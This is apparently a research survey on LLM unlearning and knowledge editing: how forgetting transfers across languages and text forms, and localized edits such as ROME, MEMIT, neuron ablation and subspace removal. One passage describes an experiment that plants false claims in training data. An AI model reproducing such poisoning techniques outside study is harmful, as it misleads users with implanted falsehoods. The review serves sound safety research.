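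The scoring program should accept "Aveiro" with or without the quotation marks that Python requires, and treat "4 March 1961" and "1961-03-04" as the same date. A table row or dictionary also contains clues, such as Tandove's occupation and birth year, so the reference model must be given the same prompt. The test should include retained facts in every form, to show whether unlearning a table row damages the model's ability to read tables in general.

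No published benchmark appears to remove a fact in prose and then test for it in a table row or a line of code. The closest ones use subject-relation-object triples to choose the facts. *GONE* (2026) takes facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and measures whether a removed fact leaks through chains of related facts or when the question is reversed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) selects 200 triples per model from YAGO3-10, a database built partly from Wikipedia, and gathers related triples from which the model might infer each one. Neither tests whether a fact removed in prose survives as a triple. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) varies the form of the request, but only between questions, fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice.

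## After unlearning in one language, what can the model still recall in others?

*Unlearning transfer* is the loss of a fact in languages other than the one used for unlearning. If a developer uses English questions to unlearn Mirela Tandove's birthplace, the model may also lose the fact in Spanish, or it may keep it almost intact. Experiments have produced both outcomes. The result seems to depend largely on which languages the model learned the fact in. The Spanish answer tends to survive if the model learned it from Spanish text, but not if the model carried it over from English.

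### The first experiments

Choi, Min and Choo (2024) ran one of the first tests in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They made BLOOM unlearn English sentences, then measured how many tokens it still predicted correctly in translations of those sentences. The score barely fell outside English, so they concluded that unlearning doesn't automatically transfer between languages.

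That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the score mostly measured how well BLOOM predicted text in each language. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English sentences to be removed and 36.6% in similar sentences not marked for removal. There was therefore no reason for its French score to fall when it unlearned some English sentences.

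Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, ran a cleaner test by planting false information. They added a false claim to each of 100 news stories. In a story about an exhibition of AI art in New York, for example, the false claim was that some of the pictures contained hidden messages meant to manipulate visitors. They trained Llama 3 8B on English articles telling the true stories, together with articles containing the false claims in one of nine languages. A model trained only on the true stories almost never made the false claims, so guessing could explain very little of what the other models recalled.

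The false claims spread unevenly between languages. When Lu and Koehn planted them in Hausa, the model repeated false information in 82 of 100 answers to Hausa questions, but in at most 11 of 100 answers to questions in any other language.

They then used gradient difference to unlearn the claims, with newly written articles as the forget set. If the claims had been planted in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers whatever the language of the question. The results were much less tidy when the claims had been planted in another language:

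| Language used for unlearning | Asked in English | Asked in the planted language | Asked in other widely used languages | Asked in other languages with little training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| The planted language | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| Twenty other languages | +30% | Not reported | +25% | +117% |
| Half English, half the planted language | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone | Nearly all gone |

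The language of the model's answers may explain part of this pattern. When the question was in a widely used language such as German, 62% of the answers about the false claims contained English and 30% contained the planted language. When the question was in a language with little training text, the model often answered in the planted language instead. Unlearning in the planted language would suppress those answers, while unlearning in English would suppress the English answers to questions in widely used languages.

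The rise after unlearning in twenty other languages is harder to explain. Lu and Koehn suggest that unlearning pushes the false claims into other languages through shortcuts, but they didn't test this. The percentages also make the change look larger than it is where false answers were initially rare, since a rise from 10 answers to 22 would be 120%.

### Unlearning in the language of learning

In the simplest case, the model learns and unlearns a fact in the same language. Skow and colleagues ran the largest test of this case. They taught three small multilingual models about TOFU's invented authors in 27 languages, using a separate copy of each model for each language. Then they measured how likely the correct answer had become in 174 combinations of language and script.

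When a model learned a fact in one language, such as a fact about Tandove in Spanish, the likelihood of the correct answer rose by an average of 0.82 if the question and answer were both in that language. It rose by 0.47 if only the question was in another language (a Hindi question with a Spanish answer), and by just 0.09 if both were (a Hindi question and answer). The models could often connect a foreign question with the fact but had trouble putting the answer into another language.

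Skow and colleagues then unlearned 20 of the authors in the language of learning. The table shows how much of the gain each method removed, where 100% matches the retain-only reference model:

| Method | Question and answer in the language of learning | Only the question in another language | Both in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
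|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

A value above 100% means that residual access is negative. If the likelihood is 0.30 before unlearning, 0.02 afterwards and 0.05 in the reference model, the removal is 0.28/0.25 = 112%. Unlearning may simply have made the model worse at that language or at questions about invented authors, so a value above 100% isn't better than complete removal.

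All three unlearning methods removed most of the access to the facts on average. RMU appeared to work perfectly in the language the facts were learned in, but it left about three-quarters of the access in the worst language, which was Russian for 27 of the 70 models compared. With SimNPO, no language was the worst for more than five models, so a developer couldn't have found the leaks by checking a short list of difficult languages. Gradient difference was the only method that left some models with no leaks (12 of the 70).

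The leaks are small in absolute terms in languages where the model could hardly give the answer before unlearning. They matter more in a language such as French, where learning a fact in another language had raised the likelihood of the French answer by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the model.

Xiang and colleagues found a similar spread in Google's Gemma 2 9B, though from a single run. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by meaning. After the model learned and then unlearned two authors' details in English, its score fell from 86 to 13 in German, from 47 to 7 in Russian and from 31 to 2 in Turkish. In Chinese it fell only from 12 to 8.

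### Unlearning in a different language

A developer often won't know which language a model learned a fact from, so they may unlearn in English a fact that came from a German newspaper. Xiang and colleagues tested every combination of five languages with Qwen2.5-7B, training it to prefer answers such as "I don't know" to the correct ones. They repeated the experiment with five random choices of authors. The table shows how the score changed in the language in which the model had learned the facts:

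| Language of learning | Score before unlearning | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning a fact worked well when done in the language the model had learned it in, and poorly in almost any other language. The exceptions were facts learned in German or Turkish, for which unlearning in English removed about half of the recall. In the other direction, unlearning in German or Turkish lowered recall of facts learned in English by only 16 or 17 points, and the Turkish figure has a margin of error of 13 points.

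After learning the facts in Turkish, the model scored only 11 when asked about them in English, so there was little English recall to remove. Yet removing it lowered the model's Turkish score by 55 points.

Xiang and colleagues explain this with a second test, in which the model had to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts, whatever the language of the question. This raised the score on English questions by 33 points for facts learned in Turkish, and the score on German questions from 11 to 72 for facts learned in English. The model could retrieve many of the facts when questioned in another language, but could not state them in that language. Training it to refuse an English question could therefore disturb a fact that it normally gave in Turkish.

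Across all language pairs, these gains had a correlation of 0.50 with the amount of forgetting that transferred. German questions had the largest gain, at 61 points, but unlearning in German removed only 17 points from English.

How far forgetting spreads also depends on the model. In Gemma, unlearning in English lowered recall of facts learned in Turkish by 83 of 91 points, in German by 79 of 95, in Russian by 60 of 90 and in Chinese by 42 of 91. Unlearning in German lowered recall of facts learned in English by 54 of 97 points, more than three times as much as in Qwen.

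### Facts learned in several languages

Real facts usually appear in more than one language. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught Aya-Expanse 8B TOFU's authors in ten languages at once, then unlearned two authors in one language. They compared gradient difference, NPO and a version of gradient difference with an extra penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. Their published probabilities give the following residual access after unlearning in English:

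| Language of the question and answer | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −10% | −10% | 18% |
| French | 16% | 3% | 67% |
| Indonesian | 23% | 11% | 77% |
| Korean | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Russian | 45% | 33% | 83% |
| Japanese | 56% | 47% | 87% |
| Hebrew | 62% | 51% | 86% |
| Arabic | 65% | 54% | 90% |
| Persian | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Hindi | 82% | 72% | 97% |

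Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly within one language. That fits NPO well, which left an average of 84% of the access in the other nine languages. It fits gradient difference less well, which left 49% in its plain version and 39% with the penalty.

General damage doesn't explain most of this spread. After gradient difference in English, the probability of correct French answers fell from 0.96 to 0.24 for the authors to be removed, but only from 0.97 to 0.87 for the authors to be kept. The comparison between methods is unequal because NPO also removed less in English, and its effect might have spread further if it had run for longer.

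Skow and colleagues avoided that problem by stopping each run at the same amount of forgetting. In another experiment, they taught models the facts in six languages and used SimNPO to unlearn them in one. The models kept 72% to 88% of their access to the facts in the other five languages, depending on the model and the set of languages. These figures are averages over the six choices of language for unlearning. When models had learned the facts in only one language and unlearned them in that language with SimNPO, they had kept about 18% of their access in other languages.

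The two experiments used different sets of languages, so the gap between 18% and around 80% isn't an exact measure of the effect, but it is too large to ignore. It is consistent with the idea that a model that learned about Tandove only in English must use its English knowledge to answer in Spanish, so damaging that knowledge affects both languages. If the model had also trained on the Spanish sentence, it would have another way to reach the answer.

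The account also predicts that adding English copies of the facts won't change how much German recall is lost to unlearning in English, since that recall would depend on German training text. In Xiang and colleagues' results, unlearning in English lowered Qwen's recall in German by 41 points when it had learned the facts only in German, and by 45 points when it had learned them in all five languages. For Turkish the figures were 55 and 49, and for Russian 10 and 19. Most of these differences are within the margin of error.

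The CLLPU results of Shao and colleagues are an exception. Their model had learned the facts in all ten languages, yet forgetting spread widely, largely through damage to other knowledge. When the researchers used NPO to remove facts only in Arabic, the model's word-overlap score on facts it was meant to keep was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages. Testing only in Arabic would have missed almost all of the damage. Some of the apparent damage may be language confusion.

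### Which languages lose facts together

Several researchers have tried to predict transfer from the similarity between languages. Xiang and colleagues chose four languages that differ in what they share with English. German shares both its language family and its alphabet, Turkish only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. In Qwen, unlearning in English transferred to German and Turkish far more than to Russian and Chinese, so the alphabet seems to matter more than the family. Names may be part of the reason, since Turkish text can keep the English spelling of an author's name, while Russian text usually doesn't.

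Farashah and colleagues compared transfer with three measures of linguistic distance. The greater the difference in syntax, the more of the removed facts survived, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for differences in the languages' inventories of speech sounds, and 0.12 to 0.17 for other differences in how sounds work. Even syntax explains only about 12% to 16% of the variation. The calculation also treats 90 pairs from only ten languages as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

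Japanese and Korean illustrate the effect of syntax, since they have similar grammar but different scripts. Unlearning with gradient difference in either language lowered the probability of correct answers in the other from above 0.9 to about 0.3. But unlearning in Korean affected English just as strongly, even though English grammar is very different.

The amount of training text in a language also doesn't reliably predict how well unlearning in that language carries over to others. After unlearning with gradient difference, the correct answers had an average probability across the other nine languages of 0.51 when the unlearning was in English, 0.54 when it was in Indonesian, and 0.68 when it was in Arabic. Yet Farashah and colleagues put Arabic in the highest class for available text, two classes above Indonesian.

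English is nevertheless a good first choice. In the experiment where models learned the facts in six languages, Skow and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and language set, and English was the best single language to unlearn in for eight of them. But after unlearning in English alone, an average of 55% of the models' answers to questions in the six languages still revealed the removed fact in full.

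Researchers also often report that transfer is asymmetric, meaning that unlearning in language A affects language B more than the reverse. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* reports asymmetry in three model families (Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23), with a pattern that varied from model to model. The evidence is strongest for large differences such as those between English and Turkish in Qwen. Smaller ones may not hold up. Farashah and colleagues point out that unlearning in Russian affected English more than the reverse, but the difference was large with only one of their three methods. With plain gradient difference it was slight, and with NPO it disappeared:

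| Method | Correct answers in English after unlearning in Russian | Correct answers in Russian after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference with penalty | 0.98 → 0.19 | 0.90 → 0.35 |
| Gradient difference | 0.98 → 0.45 | 0.90 → 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.98 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.76 |

Single examples can also mislead. In one example from Farashah and colleagues, the model is asked about an invented author's literary prize. After unlearning with gradient difference in English, the model still named the prize in French, but after unlearning with the same method in French, it could no longer name it in English. Across all 40 questions, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. French answers had a probability of 0.24 after unlearning in English, and English answers had a probability of 0.32 after unlearning in French. With so few questions, either difference could be due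 to chance.

### How measurement changes the picture

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers report their results. Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen on facts in English, then made it unlearn them in English. Unlearning lowered its score on Russian questions from 15 to 6. This 9-point loss looks trivial beside the 90 points lost in English, but it is 60% of the original Russian score. Xiang and colleagues report losses in points, while Lu and Koehn report them as percentages.

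Neither figure shows how much of the original knowledge unlearning removed. Xiang and colleagues don't subtract the score of a retain-only reference model, so some of the 15 points may have been lucky guesses. The starting score was also low partly because the model had to answer in Russian. Telling it to answer in English raised that score by 30 points. A user could have done the same after unlearning, so the score of 6 may understate what was left.

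The studies also differ in how much data they remove. Farashah and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues unlearned two authors at a time, while Skow and colleagues unlearned 20 in their main comparison. Removing more facts may make the model less likely to answer any question about invented authors, and this effect could carry over to other languages more easily than the loss of individual facts. None of the three studies tested this across languages.

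Even allowing for these differences, two results conflict. When Lu and Koehn unlearned false claims in the language they had planted them in, English answers containing the claims became 11% more common. Skow and colleagues found that using gradient difference in the language of learning usually removed facts in other languages too. Lu and Koehn translated only the forget set and seem to have kept the retain set in English. If so, the model was training on English articles about the same news stories while it unlearned the claims in, say, Russian, which may have helped the claims survive in English. Lu and Koehn also taught the claims through long articles instead of questions and answers.

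### Facts learned during pretraining

In nearly all these experiments, the model learned the facts through fine-tuning. Models learn most real facts during pretraining, the long initial training on web text. Xiang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to such facts, and cite evidence that unlearning may affect facts from pretraining and fine-tuning differently.

The most encouraging evidence concerns stereotypes, which Aya-Expanse had learned in its original training. Farashah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions such as "I know a person who is 'wealthy'. The person is:", with several nationalities and "Unknown" as the options. After they penalised the stereotyped answer and rewarded "Unknown" in English, the model chose the stereotype much less often in every language tested. NPO gave similar results.

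This doesn't show that knowledge from pretraining is easier to remove across languages, because the two kinds of training differed. The training for stereotypes rewarded a specific replacement answer, "Unknown", while the training for facts about authors only made the correct answers less likely. A model can learn to pick "Unknown" for any question of that type, in any language, and still associate a nationality with wealth. The model was also more biased in some languages than in others before unlearning, which makes the size of the transfer hard to judge.

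Choi and colleagues made models unlearn 32 real facts that they could already recall, such as which country has Paris as its capital. The unlearning covered nine languages together, with a language chosen at random for each example. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained facts lowered BLOOM's accuracy from 50.0% to 16.7% in English, from 28.1% to 10.4% in French and from 15.6% to 3.1% in Arabic.

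Removal was much harder in XGLM, another multilingual model, with 564 million parameters. Choi and colleagues' own method keeps the model close to its old predictions on retained text where those predictions were confident, and otherwise trains it on the text itself. When the training mixed languages, this method lowered XGLM's average accuracy in five widely used languages from 13.8% to 5.4%, but its English accuracy only from 28.1% to 25.0%. When they applied the same method to one language at a time, English accuracy fell to 5.2%, so the English facts could be removed.

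This experiment doesn't measure transfer, because the unlearning training covered every language tested. For a fact like Tandove's birthplace, which appears on the web in both English and Spanish, the closest evidence comes from the fine-tuning experiments in which models learned the facts in several languages. In those experiments, gentler methods such as NPO and SimNPO left most of the recall in other languages intact. A pretrained model may behave differently, because its training data usually contains a fact many times in some languages and rarely or never in others.

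## Does changing the weights that hold a fact change it in every language?

In ordinary unlearning, the training process determines which weights change. A developer using *localized removal* first looks for the layers, neurons or directions in the weights that carry a fact, then changes only those. If the model stores one record of Mirela Tandove's birthplace for English, Spanish and Persian, changing that record should remove the birthplace from all three.

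Researchers have mostly tested this idea with *knowledge editing*, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, for example by making the model say that Tandove was born in Porto instead of Aveiro. A replacement is easier to check than a removal, because a model can stop answering "Aveiro" in Spanish for many reasons, including general damage to the model, but it will rarely start answering "Porto" unless the edit also changed the fact in Spanish.

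### How an edit works

The best-known editing methods treat an MLP layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "Mirela Tandove", the first half of the layer produces a vector *k*, the *key*. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix *W* to produce a second vector, the *value*, which carries information such as Tandove's birthplace. These methods search for a new value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Porto", then change *W* so that Tandove's key produces *v*\*.

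ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) adds this matrix to *W*:

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}C^{-1}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},\qquad r=v^{*}-Wk.$$

Here *r* is the difference between the target value and the value the layer currently produces. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. Multiplying Δ*W* by *k* gives exactly *r*, so the edited layer produces the target value for the English key. Two related methods are MEMIT, which edits many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit, which also keeps the change away from directions that existing knowledge uses.

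A Hindi question about Tandove produces a different key, *k*₂. For that key, the English edit adds

$$\Delta W\,k_2=\alpha\,r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The edit applies in full to the Hindi question when the two keys are identical (α = 1) and has no effect in Hindi when they have nothing in common (α = 0).

### Edits mostly stay in one language

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, edited facts in English in a chat version of Llama-2-7B and asked about them in 12 languages. They scored the overlap between the model's answer and the new one from 0 to 100. Because overlap gives credit for partly matching answers, even an edit that failed can score well above zero. A weak method in the same tests, which fine-tunes a single layer and taught the model few of the new facts even in English, gives a rough idea of that floor:

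| Language of the question | ROME | Weak method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 53 | +43 |
| German | 61 | 40 | +21 |
| French | 56 | 40 | +17 |
| Turkish | 46 | 37 | +9 |
| Russian | 42 | 40 | +2 |
| Thai | 35 | 36 | −1 |
| Chinese | 50 | 52 | −2 |

The comparison suggests that ROME's edits barely reached Chinese, despite its score of 50 there. Wu and colleagues' proposed method scored 93 in Chinese, but it trains the model to apply an edit stated in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a change to the stored fact carries over to Chinese.

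Most editing tests start from English facts and translate them. For *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026), the researchers instead wrote 1,010 replacement facts in Chinese first, many of them about Chinese history and literature, and then produced English versions. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and measured how many tokens of the model's answers matched the new ones:

| Language of the edits | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
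|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

MEMIT's English edits seem to carry over to Chinese better than its Chinese edits do to English, but probably only because an unedited model already scores higher in Chinese. With another editing method, PMET, the model scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whichever language the edits were in. The model seems to have learned almost nothing from PMET's edits, so these are probably close to an unedited model's scores. If so, MEMIT's edits had almost no effect in the other language in either direction.

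Even within English, the edits often failed to carry over to reworded questions. After English edits, the score was 75% on the original English questions but 39% on reworded ones. Some of the failure in Chinese may have the same cause.

Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes in one layer. The Chinese and English changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.04, so they pointed in almost perpendicular directions. Editing in both languages together produced nearly the sum of the two separate changes, with a similarity above 0.97, so a developer who wanted the edit in both languages had to make it twice.

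The near-zero similarity is weaker evidence for separate records than it looks, because two random directions among millions of weights are almost always close to perpendicular. A comparison with edits based on two English wordings of the same fact would show how much of the difference comes from language. With 1,000 edits, nearly half of the neurons that the Chinese edits changed most were also among those that the English edits changed most. That is far more than chance would produce, although Hu and colleagues also describe the neurons involved as largely separate. The two sets of edits apparently changed many of the same neurons in different ways.

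### Too small a change, or a change in the wrong direction

An edit made in English can fail in Hindi because it has too little effect there, or because it has the wrong effect. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. With AlphaEdit on Llama, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

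Write *r*₁ for the change that the English edit makes for the English key, and *r*₂ for the change that an edit made directly in Hindi would make for the Hindi key. The researchers split *r*₂ into a part that points the same way as *r*₁ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$r_2=\gamma r_1+r_2^{\perp}.$$

The English edit delivers α*r*₁, so the gap between what Hindi needs and what it gets is

$$\frac{\lVert r_2-\alpha r_1\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}=(\gamma-\alpha)^2+\frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert^2}.$$

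The first term is a change of the wrong size. The second is a change in the wrong direction, which no strengthening of the English edit can correct. For ROME edits to layer 20 of Llama, the averages were:

| | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered by the English edit (α) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Needed in the English direction (γ) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
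| Needed in other directions (length of *r*₂<sup>⊥</sup> relative to *r*₁) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

In Hindi, the first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.81, so even at the ideal strength, the English edit would leave about 95% of the squared gap.

A badly chosen layer doesn't explain this. When Verma and colleagues picked the best of seven layers for each of 82 facts, the perpendicular part shrank only to between 0.77 and 0.80. They also trained the model to give the same fact more similar internal states across languages. That raised α in Hindi from 0.03 to 0.62, but the perpendicular part grew slightly and edits in Hindi succeeded about as often as before (50.2%, up from 49.6%). Success rose by 13 points in Urdu and 6 in Chinese but fell by 11 in German. The training also lowered the model's score on a separate language-understanding test.

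But a large perpendicular part doesn't always make an edit fail. The perpendicular part in German was 0.91, yet ROME's English edits succeeded for 73% of the facts in German, compared with 51% in English. Across facts and layers, the size of the gap correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much better a direct edit worked. One likely reason is that many different values can make a model answer "Porto", and *r*₂ leads to only one of them. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations, and that the model may not store the fact in the layer a method edits.

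If a Hindi question produces a key that barely matches the English one, deleting what the English key retrieves will leave the Hindi answer almost untouched. Getting the direction exactly right may matter less for removal, because removal only has to disrupt the old answer, without writing a new one.

### Switching off shared neurons

Another approach is to look for individual neurons that help produce a fact in every language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, did this in mBERT and another multilingual model, mGPT. They raised each neuron's activity step by step from a neutral baseline to its actual level and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. They classified neurons as language-independent if this total was high in every language.

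Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, extended the search to seven languages, including English, Chinese, Finnish and Korean, and to larger models. They used several wordings of each question and favoured neurons that scored high consistently. Then they erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 3 8B, averaged over the seven languages, this gave:

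| | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Facts erased | 68% | 41% |
| Facts erased, reworded questions | 62% | 36% |
| Unrelated questions with the same answer as before | 10% | 7% |

The erasure reached every language, with rates from 62% in Chinese to 81% in Finnish. But the model also changed its answer to 90% of unrelated questions, so much of the apparent erasure must be general damage. The gap between selected and random neurons suggests that some neurons support a fact in several languages, but it doesn't show that switching them off can remove the fact without damaging the rest of the model.

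A fact may also have a backup within the same language. Chen and colleagues found pairs of neurons where switching off either one made little difference, but switching off both made the correct answer much less likely. They searched only for pairs, since checking every larger group would take too long. A developer who removes the first group of neurons that seems to hold Tandove's birthplace could leave another group that still supplies it.

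Studies also disagree about where the shared neurons are. Cao and colleagues found a high proportion of them in the last few layers, while *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) reports more of them in the middle layers and the last layer. The two studies chose neurons in different ways, and a method that measures influence on the answer may favour late layers because those layers act on the output more directly.

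### Ordinary unlearning changes mostly the late layers

Xiang and colleagues, who found that forgetting often fails to spread between languages, also examined what unlearning changes inside the model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same question in English and in translation, before and after it unlearned two invented authors. They compared its states at the end of the question at every layer.

Before unlearning, the model's states for the English and translated versions of a question were similar until the late layers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Unlearning barely changed this similarity until the later layers. For the same question, the model's states before and after unlearning also stayed close in the early and middle layers and moved apart later.

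If unlearning had destroyed the record that the languages share, the middle layers should have changed more. The researchers conclude that training mainly suppressed the answer late in the model's processing, and they report that much of the knowledge could be recovered after unlearning.

The layer comparison alone is suggestive but not conclusive. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so small changes spread evenly through the model would also look largest near the end. A state also represents the whole question, so it could stay similar overall even if the small part that points to "Aveiro" were gone. Even unrelated questions had fairly similar states.

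In a second analysis, the researchers reduced the states to two dimensions and plotted them. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning formed separate clusters by layer 10. For English questions, the clusters overlapped more, though the states for each question still moved. The unlearned model didn't return to the states of the original model, which had never seen the authors, in either language. Unlearning therefore didn't undo what the model had learned, but some of its effects appeared before the last layers.

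### Subtracting the directions that carry the facts

Researchers can also look for the directions in the weights that carry a set of facts and subtract them. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. **Find the directions.** Replace the model's weights with random numbers and train it on the data to be removed, one layer at a time from first to last, with the other layers fixed. Each layer learns a matrix *T* that can use only a few directions (16 in their main experiments). Together, these directions form a *subspace*.
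2. **Protect related knowledge.** Repeat the training on similar data that the model should keep. Then take each direction *v* for the unwanted data and subtract its overlap with the directions *u*<sub>*j*</sub> for the data to be kept:

$$v'=v-\sum_j\frac{v\cdot u_j}{u_j\cdot u_j}\,u_j.$$

3. **Subtract what is left.** Rebuild the matrix from the adjusted directions and subtract it from the original weights, so that *W* becomes *W* − *T*′.

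They first used it to remove skills. When they removed Llama 2 70B's ability to solve school maths problems, its accuracy on them fell from 48% to 9%, while its accuracy on plain arithmetic fell only from 99% to 96%. When they tried to remove arithmetic while preserving the ability to solve maths problems, arithmetic accuracy fell only to 83%, probably because solving those problems requires arithmetic.

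The evidence for the method is its results, and it isn't obvious why it works. Networks trained separately usually arrange the same information differently, so directions learned from random weights need not match those in the original model.

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, the same two researchers used it to remove 20 of TOFU's invented authors in one language, then tested the model in others. They counted a forget quality above 0.1 as success, meaning that the test found no clear difference from the retain-only reference model. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

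| Language of unlearning | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.19 | below 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Italian | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Unlearning in any of the three European languages passed the test in all three, but never in Hindi script. Unlearning in Hindi written in Latin letters passed in English and in both forms of Hindi, so the obstacle between English and Hindi is partly the script. Llama 4 showed much the same divide, with unlearning in English falling short in Hindi script (0.08) and unlearning in Hindi failing in English.

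Low scores don't necessarily mean that the facts are still in the model, because the test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage. Removing the authors in Spanish cut Llama 3's utility in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.19, so it may have failed the test in Hindi partly because of damage.

The study concludes that most other unlearning methods fail to transfer between languages. Its evidence is limited, because all six of the other methods also failed the test in English on Llama 3. Their results therefore can't show whether success in English would carry over to Spanish.

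In a more revealing experiment, Lizzo and Heck took the directions for the same authors in every language and separated the part the languages shared from the part specific to each. Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language with little loss of utility. Removing the part specific to one language made it pass in that language and left the others almost unchanged. They conclude that the model keeps facts mainly in a shared store, with smaller additions for each language.

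The second result means that a model needs more than the shared part to give a fact, because losing the Hindi part stopped the answers in Hindi even with the shared part intact. The Hindi part might hold some of the fact itself, or it might only connect a Hindi question to a shared record.

### Can both readings be true?

Lizzo and Heck infer that a model has a removable shared store. Xiang and colleagues find that common unlearning methods leave the shared middle of the model mostly unchanged. Both can be true, because a targeted method could change parts of the model that ordinary unlearning mostly doesn't. Ordinary unlearning can succeed by changing only how the model puts the fact into words. Removing one language's part of the subspace similarly made the model lose the facts in that language but keep them in the others.

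There is stronger evidence that removing the shared part stops the model from giving facts than that it erases them. Lizzo and Heck measured only the model's answers. They warn in their follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, that passing such a test doesn't show that the information is inaccessible. Removing the shared part might suppress the facts in all languages but leave them recoverable.

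The shared part might also contain something broader than the facts, such as the ability to answer questions about invented authors. Utility was still high after its removal, which counts against this, since utility includes questions about authors whose facts the model should keep. A more direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would be to remove the shared part and then repeat Xiang and colleagues' layer comparison and recovery tests on that model.

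Lizzo and Heck also needed the facts in every language to find the part that the languages share. When they had data in only one language, the result depended on the language and script, much as with knowledge edits. If a developer has only English text about Tandove, the method might also remove her birthplace in Spanish and Italian, but would be less likely to work in Hindi.

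## Does unlearning a fact in one form of text remove it from other forms?

Suppose a developer trains a model to unlearn Mirela Tandove's birthplace using the question "Where was Mirela Tandove born?" The model may still give the birthplace in a multiple-choice quiz, in another writing system or in a line of Python. Researchers have tested this mostly with different kinds of English questions. In most of those tests, forgetting weakens as the request becomes less like the text used for unlearning.

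### From questions to blanks, letters and spelling

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* introduced a benchmark called ORT (Out-of-distribution Robustness Test), which covers 200 famous people that models already know from their original training. Each unlearning method uses its usual kind of text. Gradient ascent and NPO train on ordinary prose about the person. "I don't know" training uses questions, and so does its variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), which also shows the model the true answer to avoid.

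The benchmark then tests the model in four formats: a simple question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the blanks, and the spelling questions cover the same facts as the simple questions. Multiple choice and spelling require tokens that the unlearning did not suppress. If training only made the word "author" less likely after Stephen King's name, the model could still choose "B" or spell out a-u-t-h-o-r.

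For Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer fell by these percentages:

| Method | Question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out | Question about a fact to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| "I don't know" training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| ROCR (described below) | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% | 3% |

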